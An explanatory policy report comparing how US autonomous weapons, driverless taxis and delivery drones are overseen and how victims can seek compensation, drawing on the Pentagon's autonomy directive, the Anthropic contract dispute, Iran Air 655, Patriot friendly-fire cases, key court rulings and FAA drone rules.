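A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth that a hasty update could endanger American and allied troops. He asked how the Pentagon would manage the risks of any change that sped up fielding, shortened testing or gave commanders less room for judgement. He had not received a reply when NOTUS published its article. He also told NOTUS that taking humans out of decisions to kill would make it easier to go to war.

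Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, told NOTUS that a new policy could be out of date within six months. That is a good reason for annual reviews, though not necessarily for a rewrite in 90 days.

Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision, was less worried than Gallego because he trusted the armed forces to want reliable weapons. Commanders have strong reasons to avoid a drone that misses or attacks their own side. This protects civilians less well, since a weapon can destroy its target every time and still kill people nearby. Horowitz also wanted Congress to write the central role of human decisions into law.

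### A budget request 240 times larger

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group develops and tests drones and the software that coordinates them. It took over Replicator, a Biden-era programme to acquire thousands of cheap drones, mainly for use in the Pacific. The group received $225.9 million for fiscal year 2026. For 2027 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) says this appears to be the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office.

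Only $1 billion of the request was in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on a separate reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026), Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting comptroller, explains that reconciliation money is more flexible and suits one-off increases and fast-changing technology.

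By August, none of the spending bills in Congress had counted the reconciliation money, according to Washington Technology's *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans* (2026). The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Defense Subcommittee Bill Summary* lists $1 billion for the group. In November, Senate appropriators offered an additional $3 billion, which the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* describes as a way to move more drone work into the regular budget.

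| | Amount | Compared with 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Funding for 2026 | $225.9 million | |
| Request for 2027 | $54.6 billion | About 240 times |
| House appropriators | $1 billion | About 4 times |
| Senate appropriators, if their $3 billion is on top of the $1 billion in the regular request | $4 billion | About 18 times |

Even the Senate's figure would be only about 7% of the request. Congress seems to be withholding most of the money because of how the administration asked for it, not because members think the weapons are unsafe. The budget is still probably the strongest control anyone outside the executive branch has over the programme, though the group would grow quickly under either proposal.

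Lieutenant General Steven Marks, who directs the group, warned in September that its work would lose momentum without at least some of the money, as Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’* (2026) reports. Marks argued that the United States was at a financial disadvantage because an enemy could attack a $2 billion ship with a $100,000 drone. This economic case for autonomy differs from Ukraine's, which has more to do with jamming and a shortage of soldiers.

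Marks wouldn't describe particular projects because, he said, all the group's systems are classified, so outsiders can't tell how much of the money would go to weapons that select their own targets. Some of it would pay for more ordinary improvements. Marks had visited a special forces exercise where troops were using six to eight drone systems, each requiring different skills, and he wanted to standardise on one or two.

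### The planned command

Autonomous Warfare Command is meant to bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent reports that a memo of 30 November set deadlines of 7 January 2027 for sending Trump the choice of commander and 1 October 2027 for the command's initial operations. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each armed service will also set up its own component.

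Congress has to authorise a new combatant command by law. According to the memo, however, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" without new legislation. Hegseth may therefore be able to create much of the organisation before Congress agrees to it.

Directive 3000.09 already applies to combatant commands, so the new command would have to follow it. But the command's mission is to build and sustain large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems quickly. If it also gets the buying powers Hegseth wants, its staff will probably help decide which weapons need senior review while under pressure to field them.

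### The Senate committee's draft law

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own version of the command in June, as part of its annual defence policy bill. The vote was 18 to 9, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC’s $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). The bill would also write much of Directive 3000.09 into law, including the review process, so the Pentagon could no longer abolish that process by itself.

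Liang explains that the committee tried to make "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, see enough data to monitor it, intervene or end an attack, and take manual control if something failed. The weapon would also have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. This record could help investigators establish why a drone attacked the wrong vehicle, provided the record survived the explosion or the drone sent it to the operator beforehand.

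The requirements for supervision and manual control may be hard to reconcile with the main military reason for autonomy, which is to keep drones flying when an enemy jams their radios. A jammed drone can't always have a supervisor. If the provisions became law, the Pentagon could argue that a preset time limit, or an instruction to abort when the link fails, is a sufficient safeguard. If it adopted a stricter reading, it would have to rule out weapons like the V2U, which has no modem.

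The bill would also create a central repository of incidents, covering system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses could be especially useful because they can reveal serious faults without anyone being hurt, such as when a drone locks on to an ambulance and its operator stops it in time. Regulators want to know when a driverless taxi passes a stopped school bus for the same reason, even if it hits no one. According to NOTUS, the Pentagon would also have to report incidents to Congress and share details of its safety testing.

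Most of the text of these rules came from a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology, but it would categorically ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The Pentagon's operational test office would have to check that autonomous weapons work as expected against an enemy that adapts. Its director is supposed to judge weapons independently of the officials who develop and buy them. Liang reports that the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds while raising the autonomous warfare group's about 240-fold. Congress may reject the cut, and it seems set to reject most of the increase. If both proposals took effect, the office would have to test many more weapons with a third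 of its current budget, and its tests could become slower or less thorough.

Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by 15 October the full House had passed its defence policy bill, while the Senate's had only cleared committee. The version the House Armed Services Committee approved in June is less demanding than the Senate committee's. It would tell the Pentagon to update its policies and consider many of the same issues, but leave more of the details to the department. The two chambers have to agree on one text, and the Senate committee's stricter provisions may not survive. If they don't, the Pentagon will keep the power to rewrite most of its rules on autonomous weapons.

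### The dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the strictest limit on some military uses of AI came from a supplier, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The company had safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. On 9 January Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards, and in February and March the Pentagon took what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against it.

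According to Puresource News, an anonymous website, the government labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cancelled its federal contracts, and the company responded with two lawsuits. The label was more serious than the cancellations because it treated the company as a danger to the government, while ending a contract is an ordinary response to a disagreement over terms.

Anthropic argued that current models weren't reliable enough to run weapons without a human. Its position is easier to understand given that Directive 3000.09 doesn't ban fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon can rewrite the directive, and one official can waive senior review. A contract clause was therefore one of the few limits the Pentagon couldn't change alone. A model's maker may also know more than its buyers about how it fails.

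The government's case concerned who should decide how the military uses AI. A Defense Department official told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of AI lies with the human operator and the chain of command. Commanders answer to an elected president, and Congress can change the law, but voters have no say over a company's terms of service. A supplier could also endanger soldiers by cutting off a system during an operation. NSPM-11 addresses this risk by requiring agencies to make sure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or secretly make major changes to it.

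Both arguments have some force, but neither fully justifies its side's conduct. An outside check seems valuable when the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy, yet it would be odd to rely on private companies for it, since the next supplier may accept any terms. The government has good reason to want dependable suppliers, but it could have bought from companies that accepted its terms, without branding Anthropic a risk. The dispute is also harder to understand if, as the Pentagon claims, a human is always in the loop. In that case, a ban on fully autonomous weapons would have restricted the armed forces little in the short term, although they may have wanted to keep the option for later.

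Claude's reported military use was in planning, not steering drones. NOTUS reports that it helped organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. Early in the war, American forces also hit a girls' school that had been labelled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. That account doesn't show that Claude caused the mistake. But even if people approve every attack, they can still kill the wrong people when their information is wrong. Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover software that isn't part of a weapon.

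In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the supply-chain label while it considered the case. In June, NSPM-11 made the government's position general policy. It directs agencies to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against that policy, as far as the law permits. Agencies can make exceptions of up to a year where national security requires it. Puresource News reports that the National Security Agency received a waiver to use Claude Mythos, another of Anthropic's models, which would mean the government still wanted Anthropic's technology after declaring the company a risk.

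### Oversight of cars and weapons

| | Driverless taxis | American autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves them | The maker certifies the vehicle. In California, two state agencies approve the service. | The Pentagon, with senior review for some weapons |
| Who can excuse them from a rule | For vehicle design, NHTSA, after public comment | For senior review, the deputy defence secretary, with notice to Congress |
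| Who sees the data | The company and regulators, with part of it public | The Pentagon, with some reports to Congress |
| Who can stop them | The company, state agencies and NHTSA | Commanders, the defence secretary and the president. Congress can pass a law or cut funding. |

The rules for weapons are stricter in one respect. No federal official has to approve Waymo's driving software before it goes on the road, but when an autonomous weapon needs senior review, some of the Pentagon's most senior leaders must approve it twice. The directive also requires tests against an opponent who is trying to make the weapon fail, while NHTSA has no driving tests yet.

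The main difference is the regulators' independence. The officials who review a weapon work in the same department as those who want to use it, and every member of the working group that advises them is a government employee. NHTSA and California's DMV also answer to politicians, but they don't run taxi fleets, so they can refuse a company without losing anything they need for their own work.

Internal review lets Pentagon officials consider classified test results and intelligence about enemy countermeasures, and decide quickly in wartime. An outside regulator would need the same access and might understand the threat less well. Parts of Zoox's application were also confidential, but its critics could still object before NHTSA decided. With a classified weapon, people outside the government may not even know that officials are considering an approval.

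The weakness of internal oversight would be clearest if the Pentagon wanted to hide a failure. After Cruise withheld facts about its October 2023 crash, California's DMV suspended its permits within weeks. If a Pentagon office concealed a similar failure, members of Congress might find out through a required report, a whistleblower or the press. They could hold hearings, cut the weapon's funding or pass a law against it, but they couldn't suspend its use the same day.

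The two sectors also have opposite rules on shutting systems down. Zoox must be able to halt its whole fleet if NHTSA orders it to. Under NSPM-11, a company that supplies AI to the armed forces must not be able to switch it off without the government's approval. The government makes the final decision in both cases, but it operates only the weapons.

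## Iran Air 655, the Patriot and legal immunity

Pentagon reviews may keep a dangerous weapon out of service, but they give no remedy to people whom weapons injure. Victims of a driverless car can sue the company behind it, but victims of American weapons have rarely been able to sue, as the families of the passengers on Iran Air Flight 655 found.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, a US Navy cruiser, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner, over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a computerised air defence system that tracks many aircraft at once and guides missiles towards them.

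The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Flight 655 took off, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The plane flew towards the ship and didn't answer its radio warnings. According to the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the captain, Will Rogers, learned of the aircraft about four minutes before he decided to fire. Once it came within ten miles, he had less than a minute to decide.

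| | Recorded data | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing | Descending towards the ship |
| Identification signal | Mode III, which civil aircraft use | Mode II, with a code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Route | Inside the civil air corridor | Veering into an attack profile |

The false identification probably began with a stray signal. A sailor was using a device that sends a signal prompting aircraft to identify themselves, but he had to move the area it covered by hand to follow the target. It may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. He reported an F-14, and hardly anyone questioned the report.

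Another sailor then repeatedly reported that the plane was descending, although his own screen would have shown it climbing. Navy medical experts suggested this was "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress who expects an attack misreads evidence to fit it. The officer advising Rogers passed the reports on without checking his own display. The large screens Rogers was watching couldn't show altitude in real time.

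Senior officers disagreed about how much the last report of a descent mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought it "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it settled the decision. The crew of the USS Sides, another American ship nearby, judged the aircraft non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*. The evidence therefore allowed a different conclusion, although the Sides wasn't in the gunfight.

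Crowe found that Aegis had worked as designed and collected accurate data. Its designers had left people to identify the type of aircraft. But he wanted better displays, which suggests that the system presented its data badly.

Nobody was punished. Crist sent a letter of censure to the officer who had passed on the reports, but the defence secretary had it withdrawn on Crowe's advice. Crowe found no culpable conduct on the ship and held Iran mainly responsible for letting an airliner fly into a battle.

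Crowe had also given the public the first official account, which was wrong about the plane's speed, altitude and route, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported. He may have just repeated the ship's mistaken report, but he later reviewed the investigation himself, whereas Cruise had to answer to outside regulators for what it told them.

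### Koohi v. United States

Relatives of some victims sued the United States for operating the ship negligently and several companies for design defects in Aegis. In a separate case, *Nejad v. United States*, the families of four passengers sued the government and 12 contractors in US District Court.

The first group lost on appeal in *Koohi v. United States* (1992), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Most of the judges thought a court could handle a claim for damages over a military decision, since it wouldn't have to direct any operations, but the court rejected the families' claims on other grounds.

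Under sovereign immunity, nobody can sue the US government without its consent. The Federal Tort Claims Act gives that consent for many injuries but excludes claims arising from the "combatant activities" of the armed forces "during time of war". Congress had never declared war on Iran, but the court held that a significant, organised series of hostile encounters counted as a time of war if the executive branch had deliberately entered into it.

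The court gave three main reasons for the exception:

- The threat of a lawsuit makes people more careful, and Congress didn't want troops to hold back when "bold and imaginative measures" might be necessary.
- War harms countless innocent people, so it would make little sense to compensate only the few whose injuries came from negligence.
- Few Americans would want to punish their troops for what they did to save their own lives.

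The first reason turns the usual case for liability upside down. The second is less convincing, because it could equally support compensating more victims.

The government would have been immune no matter how careless the crew of the Vincennes had been, or even if they had shot down the airliner deliberately.

The companies had no sovereign immunity, but the court dismissed the claims against them too. It reasoned that in combat neither the armed forces nor their suppliers owe a duty of care to the people the military directs force against. The families therefore never got a ruling on whether Aegis was defective.

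Iran had meanwhile taken the United States to the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between countries. The two governments settled in February 1996. Under the court's *Settlement Agreement*, the United States paid $131.8 million to end this case and several unrelated ones. Of that, $61.8 million was for the heirs of 248 Iranian victims, or about $249,000 per victim. The agreement recorded "deep regret" but no admission of liability, and it barred anyone from using the settlement as a precedent. None of the money went to the Iranian government, according to Briscoe's *U.S. Settles In Downing Of Iranian Jet*.

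The families waited more than seven years. Cruise reportedly paid one injured woman at least $8 million within eight months.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On the Vincennes, people misread accurate data. In Iraq in 2003, software misread the aircraft and people went along with it.

The Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down missiles and aircraft from the ground. During the invasion, one Patriot unit destroyed a British Tornado that the system had classified as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. Another destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile. The two British airmen and the American pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

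The crew that fired on the Tornado had less than ten seconds to decide, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army Research Laboratory study of how soldiers worked with the system. Patriot units had a culture of "trusting the system without question" and trained largely through routine drills. Officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had weakened, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

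Hawley warns against blaming the operators too much. Earlier tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft. The developers didn't fully fix this, and the warning never reached the people who trained the crews.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, also found faults outside the software. The radio system that should have identified friendly aircraft "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot units often had weak connections to other radars. The Patriot also ran largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions during the 30 days of fighting, while the Patriots engaged nine Iraqi missiles.

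Those numbers help explain how a system that rarely erred could still be dangerous. Two mistakes in 41,000 friendly flights is one in 20,500. But American Patriot units made only 11 engagements, so the share of them that hit friendly aircraft was

2 / (2 + 9) ≈ 18%.

With the same nine missiles, the system would have needed an error rate of about one in 450,000 friendly flights to bring that share down to 1%. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles, the original error rate would have produced a share of about 0.2%. The calculation is rough, since many of the flights never came near a Patriot and two mistakes are a small sample. But it suggests that a weapon's error rate means little on its own, because the share also depends on how many friendly or civilian objects surround each real target. The same is true of a drone that looks for military vehicles on a busy road.

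The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, better identification of friendly aircraft and safe corridors for their return. The Army revised the software and began to change its training. It also tried out a larger command post because it no longer thought two people in a van were enough. But in the Army's 2006 tests of the new software, attacks on friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were "still all-too-frequent", according to Hawley. The request to release the software to units mostly did not address these problems.

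### Friendly fire since 2024

On 21 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which also uses Aegis, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that Navy investigators called the incident entirely avoidable and blamed miscommunication, rushed training and failed equipment.

During the war with Iran in 2026, the United States lost three F-15Es to friendly fire over Kuwait, according to congressional research cited in Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026). CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) attributes the incident to Kuwaiti forces. One of the pilots ejected safely, and about a month later an Iranian missile shot down another F-15E he was flying.

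An American F-16 went down near Iran on 4 December 2026, and the pilot survived. The US military blamed "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft, according to *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft* (Phillips, 2026). *Downed F-16 Fighter Jet 'Incorrectly Targeted' by Own Side* (Political Wire, 2026) notes that the military did not say whether that aircraft had shot the F-16 down.

The 2026 losses are weak evidence about autonomy because it isn't clear what part automated identification played in them. But they do cast doubt on the assumption that a human decision is a reliable safeguard. Supporters of autonomous weapons can fairly argue that software should be compared with real crews under stress, as Waymo compares its cars with real drivers.

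### When a weapon's maker is protected

The Supreme Court's 1950 decision in *Feres v. United States* generally bars American troops from suing the government for injuries they suffer in the course of their service. They or their families may try to sue the manufacturer instead, but the government contractor defence limits such claims.

The defence comes from the US Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, drowned after a crash off the Virginia coast. His father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inwards. The government's contract required it to open outwards. The court held that a manufacturer isn't liable for a design defect in military equipment if:

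1. the United States approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the equipment conformed to them;
3. the supplier warned the United States about dangers that it knew of and the government didn't.

The idea is that choosing a military design involves policy judgements, for which the Federal Tort Claims Act already protects the government from liability, and that suing the manufacturer would challenge the same choice indirectly. The third condition stops a company from gaining protection by hiding a known fault.

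A company generally can't use the defence for a stock product or for a feature the specifications didn't cover. In the court's example, the government specifies only an air conditioner's cooling capacity, so the maker can still be liable for leaving out a safety feature.

This defence may not suit software that learns from data. The Pentagon can specify how often a drone must recognise a tank, but nobody specifies each pattern the software learns. If the software mistakes a school bus for a tank, the maker may struggle to argue that the government chose that behaviour. The government could strengthen the maker's defence by approving the training data and test results in detail, but courts have not settled how much detail would be enough.

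In April 2026, the US Supreme Court further narrowed contractors' legal protection in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*. A soldier had sued a contractor whose employee carried out a suicide bombing at an American base in Afghanistan. The Army had found that the contractor failed to supervise the bomber as its contract required. The court let the case go ahead by six votes to three, because the government had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct at issue. Working in a war zone therefore doesn't automatically protect a company that departs from its instructions. The dissenters feared that such lawsuits would lead courts to judge military decisions and would expose sensitive documents.

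The ruling overrides the broader tests that several appeals courts had used, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026), although Congress could restore the protection by law. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reports that defence companies were expected to reconsider their risks and prices.

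The majority didn't mention *Koohi*, so it is uncertain how much of that decision's protection for manufacturers survives. A court could still hold that a weapon's maker owes no duty of care to the people the military attacks. But the families of Flight 655 sued over both the design of Aegis and the decision to fire. Lawyers in a similar case today could ask whether the Navy had approved the feature they thought defective.

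The government's own immunity also has limits. The combatant activities exception wouldn't cover a drone that crashed onto an American motorway during peacetime training. The injured could sue for negligence, although the government might claim immunity by arguing that the accident resulted from a policy choice. If the drone crashed abroad, they couldn't sue under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which separately excludes claims that arise in foreign countries.

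### The accountability gap

Some critics think autonomous weapons would leave nobody to blame for an unlawful killing. In a well-known 2007 version of this argument, the philosopher Robert Sparrow reasoned that the programmers may have warned that the weapon would sometimes make mistakes, the commander didn't choose the target, and it makes no sense to punish a machine. He concluded that if nobody can fairly be held responsible, it is wrong to use the weapon.

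Defenders of the weapons reply that a commander still decides whether to launch one, where to send it and for how long. A commander who sends a drone into a town knowing that it can't distinguish civilians from fighters could be guilty of an indiscriminate attack. The commander's country is also responsible under international law for what its armed forces do, even if no individual has committed a crime. And an honest mistake isn't normally a war crime, whether a person or software makes it.

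Flight 655 raises problems for both sides of the argument. People made every important decision on the Vincennes and the ship recorded the data, but no one was held culpable, so the gap in accountability doesn't depend on autonomy. The case also suggests that a country's responsibility may do little for victims unless somebody can enforce it. The United States paid most of the families only after Iran had brought an international case, and it did so without accepting blame.

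The Patriot shootdowns give more support to the critics. Hawley traces them to years of decisions by designers, software engineers, trainers and commanders. With so many people involved, it would be hard to convict any one of them of a crime. More autonomy would probably spread responsibility further. It would also make investigations harder. Investigators could ask the sailors on the Vincennes why they had believed the plane was descending, but with an autonomous drone they would depend on its records. That is a good reason to require such records, as the Senate committee has proposed.

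Britain's insurance for self-driving cars pays compensation without waiting for someone to take the blame, and a government could do the same when its autonomous weapons kill civilians by mistake. It would first have to acknowledge those deaths, which may be harder than funding the payments.

### The same mistake in a taxi and a drone

Suppose a driverless taxi in Florida and an autonomous drone used by American forces in combat abroad run the same recognition software, and each encounters a family's parked van. The taxi mistakes the van for a shadow and drives into it, while the drone mistakes it for a military lorry and attacks. Three civilians die in each case.

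| Whom the families might sue | Taxi | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | They can sue the taxi company for negligence. | The US government is immune. |
| Individual staff | They could sue a careless remote assistant, though the company would normally pay. | Federal law generally protects service members from personal claims over their official work. A military court could still try them for a crime. |
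| Maker of the software | They can claim that the design was defective. | *Koohi* would probably defeat the claim. It might survive if the maker had ignored the military's instructions, but this is untested since *Hencely*. |

If the taxi company paid $10 million per death, as assumed earlier, the crash would cost it $30 million. At the average rate paid for Flight 655, the government would pay about $750,000 for three deaths, or one-fortieth as much. Doubling that to allow roughly for inflation since 1996 would bring it to one-twentieth, though American law wouldn't require the government to pay the families anything. The taxi company could also face punitive damages and lose its permits in states that require them.

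This difference gives a taxi company a much stronger financial reason to avoid the mistake, but doesn't by itself give an army a reason to prefer software to people. The government would be just as immune if a pilot had misidentified the van. The choice does affect a ride-hailing company's liability, because the company can argue that a human driver is an independent contractor who is responsible for the crash, but it can't argue that about its own software.

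## Delivery drones and military ground vehicles

Delivery drones and military ground vehicles are the two remaining cases in the selection grid. A delivery drone flies, as a military drone does, but under civilian law. A military ground vehicle must handle obstacles on the ground, as a driverless car does, but no state licenses it, and the federal safety standards for cars exempt vehicles built under contract for the armed forces.

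### The line-of-sight rule

In 2012 Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, to integrate drones into American airspace, according to FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations*. The agency's general rules for small commercial drones took effect in 2016. FAA's *Part 107* (2025) applies to drones under 55 pounds. The pilot must be able to see the drone throughout the flight, and either the pilot or an observer must keep watching it. They may wear glasses or contact lenses but can't use binoculars or a video feed to meet these requirements.

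Pilots of crewed aircraft avoid collisions partly by looking out of the window. A drone has nobody on board to look, so someone on the ground has to do it. Part 107 also limits each pilot to one drone at a time, requires drones to give way to all other aircraft, and generally bars them from flying over people unless those people are involved in the flight or under shelter.

A typical delivery drone flies 3 to 10 miles to its customer, too far for anyone at the shop to watch it. The FAA can waive its line-of-sight rule for a company that inspects power lines at that distance, but not for one that carries other people's property for pay, according to eCFR's *List of regulations subject to waiver*. A delivery drone therefore needs a different permission from an inspection drone, even if both fly the same route.

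### How Wing and Zipline got permission

Wing, Alphabet's drone delivery company, and its rival Zipline are legally small airlines, though they are often said to have waivers. Each has an air carrier certificate under Part 135, the rules for on-demand flights such as charters, and an exemption from the rule that pilots must see and avoid other aircraft. The FAA's *Final Programmatic Environmental Assessment, Finding of No Significant Impact* (2026) describes Part 135 as the only current way to make paid deliveries beyond the pilot's sight.

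A company applying to deliver packages by drone goes through five phases of certification, during which the FAA examines how its drones avoid other aircraft. The agency also exempts the company from rules that make no sense for a drone, such as the requirement to carry flight manuals on board. The FAA's *Package Delivery by Drone (Part 135)* explains that the company must follow local zoning rules for the hubs where its drones take off and land.

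UPS made its first flight under such a certificate in September 2019, carrying medical supplies across a hospital campus in North Carolina, according to the FAA's *Operations of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Deliveries*. Zipline got its certificate in June 2022. In 2023 the FAA let it deliver without human observers on the ground, which Flying's *Zipline Drone Delivery Secures Latest BVLOS Approval in Wave of FAA Exemptions* describes as a way to cut costs and serve wider areas. But FreightWaves' *Zipline secures key operational approval for drone package deliveries* reports that the exemption covered only Salt Lake City and Bentonville, Arkansas, and expired in September 2025. By July 2025 eight companies had certificates for drone delivery.

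A certificate doesn't limit the size of the business, but the company may fly only in areas that the FAA has listed in its operating approval. It must apply again to add an area or a hub, or to change its hours. Waymo similarly needs approval from California's DMV to add territory. The drone reviews typically take six to eight months, partly because federal law requires the FAA to study the environmental effects. Between November 2021 and July 2025, the agency completed more than 20 of these studies for individual proposals. Every one found no significant impact, though the reviews may have led companies to choose better sites.

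In July 2026 the FAA finished a nationwide study that should let many new drone delivery hubs open without a separate study of their own. It covers hubs with up to 1,150 deliveries a day, and the busiest must be at least 600 feet from homes and other places where noise matters. Drones must also stay 1,000 feet from occupied bald eagle nests and fly at 350 feet or higher over coastal areas where manatees may live between June and October.

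Before each flight, the company must also choose emergency landing places where people are unlikely to be, such as farmland or woods. Its drones generally can't fly over outdoor crowds or over schools during school hours, and they may cross a busy road but not follow it.

### The proposed Part 108 rule

In August 2025 the FAA proposed rules, called Part 108, to make it routine to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight. They would cover drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds, including cargo, and flying up to 400 feet above the ground (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025, *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule*). That weight limit is 12 times the maximum in the FAA's study of delivery drones. The proposal also covers how companies build drones, keep them away from other aircraft and report on their operations (FAA, 2025, *Beyond Visual Line of Sight (BVLOS)*). AUVSI, a trade association for makers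 of uncrewed vehicles, complains in *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations* that the existing "patchwork of waivers and exemptions" has made it hard for companies to grow.

Part 108 was still not final on 3 December 2026, four days before Congress's deadline. The White House office that reviews regulations had held the final version since 10 July, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). The FAA had published the proposal almost 11 months late.

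The main dispute is over who gives way. At present a drone must yield to every other aircraft. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position electronically would have to yield to a Part 108 drone in some circumstances. It would keep the right of way when using an airport or heliport, in busy controlled airspace, and over the most densely populated areas. The change would spare delivery companies the difficult job of detecting aircraft that don't broadcast. But the pilot of an old propeller plane may not see a small drone in time to avoid it, and would have to buy broadcasting equipment to keep the right of way elsewhere.

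The FAA reopened public comment on these provisions in January 2026 in *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*. Ryan reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's plans for preventing collisions between drones and crewed aircraft.

The FAA expects deliveries under the rule to begin one to two years after it is final, because industry bodies must first write technical standards and the agency must accept them. Until then, companies will keep using Part 135. Industry officials consider the rule a starting point for commercial growth, according to Aviation Week's *Waypoint*.

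### How far deliveries have spread

Walmart (2026) announced its millionth drone delivery in May 2026. Wing and Zipline fly the drones, and the service covered 66 stores in five metropolitan areas. About 40% of the million deliveries took place from February to April, which is about 4,500 a day, or roughly 68 per store. That daily number per store is around 6% of the maximum in the FAA's nationwide study, so noise limits aren't holding down the number of deliveries at most stores.

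Walmart's drone delivery service is still tiny compared with the rest of its business, which delivered more than 3.5 billion items on the same or next day in a single quarter, according to EMARKETER's *Walmart and Wing aim to reach 40 million US consumers via drone*. Amazon's drones serve only parts of Texas and Arizona. Waymo gave 1.5 million rides in California in September 2026, more than all the drone deliveries Walmart had announced by May.

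Drone delivery should keep growing. In January, Walmart and Wing announced that they would add 150 more stores, including some in Los Angeles and Miami (Axios, *Walmart expands drone delivery with Wing to 150 more stores*, 2026). In June, Wing (2026) named seven more metropolitan areas, which would bring the total to nearly 20. The two companies plan to have more than 270 locations by 2027, within reach of 40 million Americans.

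These companies have been growing under the old rules, so area-by-area approval slowed them but didn't stop them. In September 2025 a Walmart executive credited "the regulatory environment" with making drone delivery a viable business (Fortune, 2025). The executive may have been thinking partly of the coming Part 108, but the FAA had also become more willing to grant exemptions.

Zipline's history suggests that regulatory permission matters. It began delivering blood in Rwanda in 2016, nearly six years before it got its American certificate, and by January 2026 it had made two million deliveries worldwide, DroneXL (2026) reports. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the FAA, because American skies have more small aircraft and a Rwandan hospital waiting for blood had a better reason to accept some risk than a customer waiting for a retail order.

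Battery life, as well as regulation, limits where delivery drones can fly. It is the main reason most deliveries are within 5 to 10 miles of a hub. Even with no regulator, a company would have to build a network of hubs before it could cover a large city, whereas a Waymo car can cross the city and charge later.

### When cars had the lighter rules

In 2015, drones faced much more regulation than driverless cars. A company needed an individual exemption from the FAA to fly even a small drone commercially, whereas driverless cars had few rules, some of which Google had helped bring about. Nevada passed the first state law on driverless cars in 2011 after Google lobbied for it. Stanford CIS's *Drones vs. driverless cars* quotes the law professor Ryan Calo as saying of the early rules that "they did exactly what Google wanted them to do". Bryant Walker Smith, another law professor, thought Google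 might regret seeking laws so early, because the technology could outgrow them.

Delivery drones and driverless cars started from opposite legal defaults. Aviation law generally prohibits an aircraft from flying until officials approve it. Traffic law assumes that a car has a driver, but many states had no law expressly prohibiting a car without one. Cars were also easier to tolerate at the time because Google kept employees at the wheel of its cars, so permissive laws put few driverless cars on the road.

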